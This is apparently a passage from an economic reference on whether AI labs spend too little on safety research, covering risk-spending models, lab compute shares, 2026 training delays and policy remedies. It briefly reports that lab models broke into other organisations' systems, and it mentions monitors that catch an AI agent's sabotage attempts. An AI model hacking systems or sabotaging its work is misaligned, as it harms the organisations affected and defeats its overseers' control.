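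Some of the data already exist. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability research than leading universities did. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) measured how influential papers about language model safety were, using citations and the number of people who bookmarked their code. It found that papers presenting benchmarks were more influential than other papers when the topic was getting round a model's safeguards, but less influential when it was invented facts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers using a list of 35 labs and other groups.

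These counts show which work is influential, but not how much it influences rival labs. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looks more closely at who cites whom, but it covers AI research in general rather than safety research. Somebody may have counted safety citations between labs, but that count wouldn't show whether the lab that cited a method used it.

### How far the average can carry over

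If the average for other industries also held for AI labs, labs would be doing too little capability research too. The estimates behind that average count additional output as a gain and leave out any danger that comes with it. Most people who worry about AI safety would not accept that conclusion, so they can't simply use the same average to show that labs do too little safety research.

Some kinds of research also differ greatly from the average. Suppose a lab keeps a safeguard secret and uses it to win customers. Other labs learn only a tenth as much from it as firms learn from ordinary research, and it takes twice as much business from them as ordinary research would. With Bloom and colleagues' other numbers unchanged, the private return would be about 29 percent and the social return about 14 percent. Labs would then do too much of this research unless each dollar spent on it also prevented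 at least 15 cents' worth of harm to outsiders a year. A filter that prevents serious fraud may meet that threshold, though one that mainly prevents rude answers may not.

The average is a better guide to safety methods that labs publish, since rivals probably learn at least as much from these methods as from ordinary industrial research. Bloom and colleagues also found higher social returns for the largest firms than for the smallest, because large firms tended to work in fields where many others could use their results. Labs are in a similar position, since they build similar models. Any harm that outsiders avoid would add to the social return. Private incentives therefore seem more likely to produce too little research than too much on published methods, at least those that don't also speed up dangerous capabilities.

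The claim that the best amount of research is two to four times the actual amount applies much less well to AI safety. It depends on how quickly returns fall as researchers do more, and the estimates of that come from data on economic growth. Safety research may run out of experienced staff or good ideas long before its budget quadruples. It could also need far more than four times as much money, if a small reduction in the chance of disaster is worth enough.

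## What labs spend compared with what reducing the risk is worth

We can also estimate whether society spends too little or too much on safety without knowing how rivals affect each other's profits. If spending more would prevent harm worth more than the added cost, society is spending too little, whatever the reason.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much is worth spending to reduce the danger that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones also wrote the growth studies with Williams, but he is not the Jones of Jones and Summers. His estimate covers spending on any way of reducing the danger, not only research, and by anyone, not only labs.

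### What people would pay to avoid the risk

American agencies that write safety rules value a life at about \$10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks. If people would each pay \$1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, 10,000 of them would together pay \$10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, a person would pay \$100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, more than the country's annual output per person of about \$85,000. Jones reasons that if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spending 5 to 10 percent of income on it every year could be appropriate, provided the spending reduces the danger.

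Jones compares this with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP as people cut back their activities. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. He admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 also had a private reason to do so, because it lowered their own chance of infection, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets almost none of the benefit personally.

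### How the model works

In the model, a catastrophe either happens or doesn't happen at the end of a period of $T$ years. Until then, society spends a share $s$ of its GDP on reducing the risk. One can write the risk that remains as

$$\delta = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money can remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of that removable part that disappears if society spends one full year's GDP. The exponent $sT$ is total spending measured in years of GDP.

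In the main scenario, the risk is 1 percent and the period lasts ten years. Money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This leaves $0.5^{1.58}$, or about a third, of the removable part, so the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

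Jones then changed one assumption at a time. The best share fell to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk was 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. It rose to 29.5 percent if people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one. It fell to 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk instead of 50, and to zero if it would remove only 10 percent.

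He also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. He concludes from this that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

### Counting all ten years of spending

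The March 2025 draft seems to undercount the cost. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk in the main scenario would be worth about 0.6 years of GDP, but the spending he recommends costs 1.58 years of GDP, more than twice as much. His equation multiplies the spending's effect by ten years but counts only one year of lost consumption.

Each entry in the table is the best share of GDP to spend per year. The calculations include the cost of all ten years and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The corrected figures are this reference's own.

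| Removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Jones's result, 1% risk | Corrected, 1% risk | Corrected, 5% risk | Corrected, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8% | 0 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the full cost included, a 1 percent risk does not justify any spending in the main scenario. The same is true in all of Jones's variations except the one with a future generation, where the best share to spend drops from 29.5 to about 5 percent. Most of his random runs would probably also give zero spending, because they assume a risk of 2 percent or less.

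Heavy spending could still be justified if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. At 5 percent, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the spending is as effective as he assumes. If it is much less effective, optimal spending is zero even at 10 percent.

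### What the next billion dollars would have to achieve

For today's labs, the effect of a little more spending matters more than the best share of GDP. The model's estimate of that effect is quite pessimistic. American GDP is about \$29 trillion, so if spending a full year's GDP halves the removable risk, the first \$1 billion removes only about 0.0024 percent of it. With an initial risk of 1 percent, that lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 8 million.

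Valued at \$10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth \$3,400 trillion. Spending \$1 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million. Even at a risk of 1 percent, more spending would be worthwhile if the first dollars reduced risk about two and a half times as effectively as the model assumes. That seems easy to achieve in a field where researchers can still choose the most promising problems. However, nobody can measure a reduction as small as one in 3.4 million.

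A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) raised a different objection. Some health charities save a life in poor countries for about \$5,000, or one two-thousandth of \$10 million, so the same money could save far more people there. This is a good reason for a donor to hesitate. But the US government, which routinely spends millions to save one American life on the roads, would be inconsistent if it refused to spend as much to save one from AI.

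### What labs and outside funders spend

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

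Anthropic also reported that safety accounted for 12 percent of the computing power used for research that AI agents carried out, as The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains. Since safety's share of all research computing was 6 percent, its share in the rest of Anthropic's research must have been below 6 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) mistakenly described the 12 percent as the share of research done by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is a different activity from research.

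The 6 percent probably understates Anthropic's effort, because the company counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, so safety's share of staff or money could be higher. But the figure is one company's own estimate for a single week, and Anthropic may well do more than most labs. The 6 percent is close to the 5 percent that Gan took as the usual share in his model of the race.

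The percentage also depends on what one divides by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a made-up example of a lab that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for filters that protect its products. The other research is 4 percent of the lab's total computing power but 6 percent of its research computing. Including the filters raises the share of the total to 8 percent, and the rest goes to capability research, serves customers or sits idle.

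OpenAI's main published figure is for the extra computing power it needed for new monitoring. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that figure. Monitoring may prevent accidents, but most of the 20 percent is used to watch models, not to find out how to make them safer. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI does three times as much safety research as Anthropic.

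Totals for the whole field are less reliable. Impatient_Longtermist cites an estimate that the world spent just over \$100 million on AI safety in 2024. That figure is two years old and probably leaves out most of what labs spend internally. If a lab used \$10 billion worth of computing power for research in a year, 6 percent of it would be \$600 million, about six times the global estimate.

The same post compares the \$100 million with 1 percent of American GDP, about \$290 billion, and concludes that spending is thousands of times too low. It relies on Jones's uncorrected results and on a spending total that leaves too much out. But even if true spending were \$10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of American GDP, the corrected model would recommend over 200 times as much, assuming that the risk is 5 percent and that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable part of it.

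### What a gap would show

If those assumptions about risk and effectiveness are right, society spends too little on reducing the risk. That wouldn't show that knowledge spillovers are the cause, or that all the extra money should go to research, since security, monitoring and slower development could also reduce the risk.

Harm to outsiders is enough to explain the gap. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around \$1.3 trillion, which is the most its shareholders can lose on their shares. A safety project that costs \$1 billion and earns nothing else pays for them only if it lowers the chance of losing everything by at least one in 1,300. For American society, a reduction of one in 3.4 million is enough. A project that lowered the chance by one in 100,000 would bring the public benefits worth 34 times its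 cost, but Anthropic would lose nearly the whole \$1 billion on it.

As with any shared hazard, this gap would remain even if nothing leaked to rivals. A gap for catastrophic risk also doesn't show that labs spend too little on the safety features that customers notice. Tsoy's argument that companies may overspend on those features is compatible with Jones's model.

Jones now has a personal interest in the subject. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* names him among three economists who left academic jobs in 2026 to join the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. Jones wrote the draft more than a year earlier.

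### Why labs did more in 2026

At the start of 2026, commercial pressure seemed to be drawing resources away from long-term work. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cited ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. The article linked the change to competition from Google and Anthropic. Researchers outside the main language-model teams said they often couldn't get enough computing power to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied this and said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. The dispute was about exploratory research in general, but exploratory safety research has the same commercial weakness.

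By August OpenAI was slowing down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that it paused one stage of training for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which moved the start from November to January. More than 100 employees, including some senior team leaders, were then switching to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Much of the new effort is therefore protection and engineering, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those employees do research.

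The increase in safety work in 2026 doesn't prove that labs did too little before. If models became more dangerous, the best amount of safety work rose too, and labs may have kept up with it or fallen further behind. The implications for private incentives depend on why safety work increased.

Profit is one possibility. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the figure of about 7 percent mentioned earlier understates the rise. Safety can also help a lab hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right,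 private incentives to do safety work are stronger than a model that includes only customers would suggest. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in, and rivals could then copy what sounds good to recruits even if it does little for safety.

Labs may also have feared what governments would do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but a company can worry about new rules without a specific incident prompting it. Hashim reports that the White House had already held up the release of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic over cyber risks. A lab that can't release a model loses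 sales, so government pressure turns part of the public's risk into a private cost. If that pressure led labs to put more effort into safety, the market alone was providing too little, and the extra effort might disappear if the pressure did. But the pressure was inconsistent, since President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules in September.

If conviction explains the increase instead, Anthropic is doing more than its private incentives require, and its behaviour is a poor guide to what another lab would do. Its new shareholders might also be less willing to pay for the extra effort. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that several of its choices were costly, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also relays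 the critic Nathan Calvin's list of choices that count against this claim, such as deals for \$500 billion of computing power and a new safety policy that dropped promises to slow down or stop unilaterally.

The most direct evidence for coordination comes from Anthropic's report on its computing power, in which the company says it would expect its figures to shift if labs coordinated on a slower pace. This is what one would expect if each lab wanted to put more into safety but feared falling behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that OpenAI published a measure of its training progress in November in the hope that labs would agree on common limits, although this gave competitors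 a clearer view of its position.

But neither OpenAI's pause in August nor Anthropic's delay in November came with a promise from rivals to do the same. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If it does so while its rivals keep training, coordination won't explain the delay well, and profit will explain it convincingly only if customers or investors reward the company for waiting.

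## Policies proposed to correct the error

Labs might neglect safety research because rivals would copy the results or because they are in a race, and these causes need different remedies. Most proposals address one cause, and some would make another worse, so it matters what each policy would do if its supporters have misjudged the problem.

### Paying for benefits that go to others

The traditional remedy for knowledge spillovers is public funding. Trout, whose own proposal is compulsory insurance, still calls public grants essential for exploratory safety research. A public funder can choose topics that companies neglect, fund universities instead of AI labs, and require researchers to publish their results.

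The UK's AI Security Institute started a programme of this kind, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It began with about £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, along with computing power. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers. OpenAI and Microsoft had joined by February 2026, when the fund reached about £27 million. The labs are jointly paying for research that all of them can use, but the sums are small compared with the \$600 million a year that the large lab in the earlier example would spend on safety research.

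If labs already do enough safety research, a grant may pay for research they would have done anyway. A lab that expects to earn 12 from a project costing 10 would do the project without a grant, so giving it 5 would not change its plans. Grants also can't quickly increase the number of experienced researchers, so some of the money may go into higher salaries.

With a tax credit, the lab chooses the project and the government refunds part of the cost. Trout lists two proposals for AI: Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2024), on tax policy for systems that are safe by design, and a plan for security tax incentives from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A credit is simple to run, but it helps most with projects that were already nearly profitable. The fraud project in the earlier example would need a credit covering more than 60 percent of its cost. A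 credit that generous would tempt labs to call their capability research safety research, and a method that makes a model both safer and more useful could honestly be called either.

Prizes pay only for results, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed. A purchase commitment is similar, but the funder promises to buy the product at a set price once it exists. In 2009 donors promised \$1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. A government could promise to pay for a monitoring system that catches a given share of an AI agent's attempts at sabotage.

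Both methods require a test of whether somebody has solved the problem. But where a good test exists, AI agents can already search for solutions cheaply, as Chen and colleagues showed, so prizes seem to suit the work that least needs them. Prizes for the tests themselves may be better. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety offered \$250,000 for new safety benchmarks in a competition called SafeBench. A large prize could also start a patent race like the kind Loury described, in which several teams secretly pay for the same discovery.

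### Subsidies and minimum standards in Tsoy's model

Tsoy modeled the effects of subsidies and safety rules on one lab and the firms that build products on its system. The right policy depends on how many firms there are. Under his formulas and the same settings as before, three firms that collect all their own safety data have about 11 percent less than the amount that is best for market welfare. A subsidy of one sixth of the cost would bring them exactly to that amount. Ten firms already have about 4 percent too much, and the same subsidy would raise the excess to 18 percent.

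Subsidising the lab, by contrast, can lower the cost of safety without making products safer. In the earlier example, the lab stopped at 6.25 units of safety data, although 25 would have been cheapest for the industry. If the government paid half the lab's costs, the lab would collect 25. Each firm would then cut its own data collection by an equivalent amount, so the products would be no safer, but the same level of safety would cost 6.25 less overall. The subsidy makes products safer only if the firms rely entirely on the lab's data, or if the subsidy is large enough that they stop collecting their own.

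A regulator could get the same result without public money by requiring the lab to collect 25 units. That would leave the lab 6.25 worse off and the firms 12.5 better off. Tsoy finds that a moderate requirement raises industry profit and market welfare as long as the firms still collect some data themselves. If the requirement is too strict, the lab may leave the market.

A minimum safety level for finished products is riskier. It does nothing if firms already exceed it. If it forces them to do more, Tsoy finds that the lab never does less safety work in response, but firms' costs rise and some may stop using AI. Where competition has already pushed firms beyond the best level of safety, a stricter minimum can reduce welfare. Higher fines for accidents also lead to more safety work and lower profits.

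These results assume perfect enforcement and leave out catastrophes. A minimum level that looks wasteful for a holiday-booking chatbot could be far too low for a model that can help with a cyberattack. The European Union has gone furthest with binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

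### Why cheaper computing power can make labs less safe

Funders often support safety research with computing power, but a lab can use the same chips to make its models more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when somebody changes the price of computing power for labs in a race. Each lab in their model divides its computing power between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety:

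$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power a lab uses for performance and for safety, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive each use is. Performance is $p$, and $s$ is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, so an $s$ of 3 means a 75 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

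When the labs are identical, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If $\theta$ is 1.5 and a lab doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent, because the added performance creates more risk than the added safety spending removes. A tax on computing power would then reduce the risk. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19 percent, so the tax would increase the risk.

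Subsidising one lab can also fail, because a modest subsidy may only intensify the race. A very large subsidy works because it puts the lab so far ahead that its rivals can't really compete, which lets it concentrate on safety. When safety gets much harder as performance improves, halving the price for the more productive lab is better than halving it for its rival, but at high values of $\theta$ subsidising neither is better still.

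Subsidizing the more careful lab isn't always right either. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, helping the lab that feared a disaster more led its less careful rival to cut corners to keep up. When the less careful lab got the subsidy instead, it felt less pressure, and the careful lab didn't sacrifice as much safety in response. Subsidizing the more careful lab works reliably only when one lab thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does and the danger comes solely from the lab that wins.

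These are patterns from numerical tests, not proofs. The very large subsidy also works only because the winner's reward is fixed. If a lab could earn more by improving its model further, it might keep racing even with no rival behind it. The results don't apply to grants that pay for safety research alone, so a funder could avoid much of the problem by paying for researchers or particular projects instead of providing computing power.

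### What competition law allows

Labs could avoid some duplication by testing each other's models, reporting accidents to one another or building tools together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already has a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary agreement to share information.

Lawyers may advise labs not to collaborate much further. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American law bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The federal government, the states and private companies can all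 sue, and private plaintiffs can normally claim three times their losses.

Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably survive such a case. Testing each other's models or sharing accident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns unless labs also exchange prices or release dates. But a lab may avoid even lawful cooperation if it fears an expensive investigation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to say what kinds of safety coordination they would permit.

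An agreement to pause development is harder to defend under competition law, because a court could treat it as a restriction of output. Felstead assesses four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. A lab that pauses on its own is legally safe, since it has made no agreement. A contract in which labs promise to pause together is legally very risky. Labs have a somewhat better defence if they each sign up with the same auditor and promise to pause when the auditor finds a danger in any of their models. A pause that the law requires doesn't violate competition law.

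Felstead suggests several remedies:

- Congress could widen a 1993 law on joint research. That law already guarantees many research ventures judgment by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit claims to actual losses. It protects only work done under a contract and excludes restrictions on output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about serious AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill, under which regulators could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
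- Regulators could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and say explicitly that joint safety research is acceptable.
- Labs could describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask in advance how it would respond.

The last two don't need Congress, which Felstead considers gridlocked, but they protect labs less. Guidelines don't stop private lawsuits, and a new administration can change them. The legal uncertainty remained in autumn 2026, when six companies promised the White House that they would meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that those meetings might raise competition concerns.

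### Compulsory sharing can reduce research

A government could also simply order labs to publish their safety findings. That would end much of the duplication, but a lab has less reason to pay for a discovery it must give away. The two firms in the earlier leakage example show how much this can matter:

| | Research by each firm | Fall in each firm's cost per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Firms keep findings secret and choose budgets separately | 5.0 | 5.0 |
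| Firms keep findings secret and agree on budgets | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Firms must share everything but choose budgets separately | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Firms share everything and agree on budgets | 5.7 | 11.4 |

Compulsory sharing on its own saves the firms money but doesn't make accidents rarer. If the firms may also agree on their budgets, the cost per sale falls more than twice as far. An agreement on budgets without sharing only cuts safety spending. This supports making any exemption from competition law conditional on sharing results. Felstead's proposals would make sharing easier but wouldn't require it.

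Compulsory sharing looks better than this if the firms would otherwise have paid for the same discoveries.

Requiring labs to report accidents and dangerous abilities gives them a reason not to look for dangers. The rule works better if labs must also test for dangers, or if an outsider runs the tests. Labs that share their tests lose the independent checks that make some duplication worthwhile.

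### Publishing capability research to end the race

The same weakening of incentives could be useful if the research is dangerous. Gan considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry to win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would bear the full increase in danger from its own work instead of a third of it. In the model, labs would voluntarily choose the slow pace that a common rule would set, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 6 percent.

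This is an ideal case, and Gan names three ways reality falls short of it. If labs publish after a delay, each still gets a head start. If they keep some research private, they still have a reason to race on that part. Foreign rivals can also read what the labs publish, which the model leaves out. Gan treats the danger as AI systems pursuing goals of their own, so his result excludes the help that published methods would give to criminals.

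Labs have been disclosing less, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest. If the danger turned out to be small, full publication would cause the shortfall in useful research that Arrow described. Publishing only safety findings, or only the share of computing power that goes to safety, would not have the same effect on the race as full publication.

### Making labs pay for harm

When a lab ignores harm to outsiders, the most direct remedy is to make it pay for that harm. The fraud project spared outsiders harm worth 20. If the lab had to compensate every victim, the project would earn it 24 instead of 4, and the lab would fund it. But if only one victim in five could prove that the model caused the harm, the project would earn 8, less than its cost of 10.

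Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under a negligence standard it pays only if it was careless. Courts tend to judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does. Trout prefers strict liability, partly because an industry can limit what it pays under a negligence standard by keeping its customary precautions modest.

He would also require insurance, but only from a few leading developers and only for named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about \$2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, which insurers would otherwise insist on excluding, and a developer could not meet the requirement by buying cover from its own subsidiary. Insurers who spoke to Trout might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount,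 but he expects them to refuse to cover much more than \$500 million.

Trout wants that refusal to push labs into forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the labs didn't form one, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. A mutual would have good reason to pay for safety research, because its owners would benefit from every accident the research prevented. The exploratory project in the earlier example cost 100 and was worth 50 to each of three labs. Through a mutual, each lab would pay only about 33.

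The model for this is the American nuclear industry. Its mutual insurer sells only to members of the institute that operators founded after Three Mile Island, and it uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. However, the plants had liability insurance before the accident, from an ordinary insurer that employed its own engineers. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better, but it also shows that insurance doesn't guarantee safety.

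Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. A mutual that charged too little would have this effect, and nobody has the accident data to set the right premium for an AI catastrophe. Trout also warns that a mandate would change very little if it had low limits and covered many firms and every kind of accident, because the largest companies would insure themselves. Even his preferred version covers only a tiny part of the possible harm. A \$2 billion liability isn't much of a threat to a company worth over a trillion dollars, so the case for the mandate depends largely on whether the mutual would inspect its members and fund research.

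Trout doesn't expect an insurer to pay for research into entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' products. When he wrote in 2025, his mandate was still a proposal, and insurers had begun to cover small and medium accidents with AI products but not catastrophes.

### Requiring labs to spend more on safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. If that share were measured in computing power, it would be more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent.

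Gan's model suggests that requiring labs to devote a set share of their computing power to safety would reduce risk less when they are racing. When he raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raised capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Had capability research stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent, judging by his results for more productive safety research. The faster race therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk.

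That response may be exaggerated, because labs that spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety and 75 percent on capability research have none left to serve customers, and a real lab would soon run out of money. The remaining risk is very high, and in the model most of it comes from speed. If labs followed a common rule on speed, a 25 percent safety share would leave a risk of 4.1 percent, not much lower than the 5.8 percent with a 5 percent share.

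A required share also doesn't specify which safety research a lab should do. A lab could meet it with work that mainly attracts customers, or by reclassifying research that serves both safety and capability as safety research. Promised shares can also mislead. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the superalignment team, which it later disbanded. Computing power grows so quickly that a fixed amount soon becomes a small share of the total.

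If labs already do too much of some kinds of safety research, a required share would add to the waste. Bengio and his co-authors had in mind research on problems such as controlling very capable systems, and labs seem unlikely to be doing too much of that. A rule that covered all "safety" spending would be harder to defend.

### Limits on speed and on the number of labs

A common limit on speed addresses the race directly, but Gan finds that a short delay is not nearly enough. If labs could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best common rule would reduce the risk from 75 to 47 percent. With no limit on the delay, the best rule would reduce it to 6 percent.

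Slowing down helps much less if only one lab does it. When one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent. The cut achieves about a quarter of what the same limit would if it applied to every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a lab that can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, whether rivals respond this way to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would keep without winning it.

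Even labs that want a slower race can't rely on promising each other to slow down, because each would gain by secretly breaking the promise, and the promise itself might be illegal. A legal limit on speed removes the risk of illegality, and inspections might deal with secret violations. This gives labs a selfish reason to support regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026). As of December 2026, the leading labs had no binding limit on speed.

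Gan's calculation leaves out the benefits of AI to customers. A speed limit would mainly postpone those benefits if the race is less dangerous than he assumes, or if labs learn little about safety while they wait.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider reducing the number of labs. In their model this makes the race slower and safer, but it concentrates power and conflicts with the usual aim of competition policy. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed could provide a safer route to advanced AI and encourage private labs to be more careful, if it stayed out of the race.

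Limits on computing power are less dependable. When there are few firms, extra resources make AGI safer in this model, so a limit would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues give a similar warning based on a different argument. A government would therefore need to know a good deal about the industry before limiting computing power for the sake of safety.

### The White House Accord

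The main American policy so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

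Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team must check that these controls work, and so must an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method.

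The Accord has no penalties, but it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

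The Accord barely covers research sharing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which will probably spread some knowledge. But they don't have to publish safety findings, pay for joint research or make audit results public. An auditor that worked for several labs might carry general lessons from one to another, as METR's staff may have done, but the Accord doesn't require labs to use the same auditor.

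It also doesn't limit speed or set a minimum budget for safety research, so Gan expects it not to change the race. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs' safety work more effective, but in his model labs would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of that gain by going faster. He doesn't measure how well the audits would work. If an auditor catches a failing safeguard before a model is released, the public benefits whether or not the lab does any more research.

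The table lists the main policies with the fault each is meant to correct.

| Policy | Fault it corrects | When it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and public research | Benefits that go to others | The research also speeds up dangerous capabilities |
| Tax credits | Benefits that go to others | Labs relabel capability research as safety research |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Benefits that go to others | Teams duplicate work in secret, or the test rewards the wrong thing |
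| Minimum safety levels | Too little safety work by labs or their customers | Firms already do too much, or the rule drives them out of the market |
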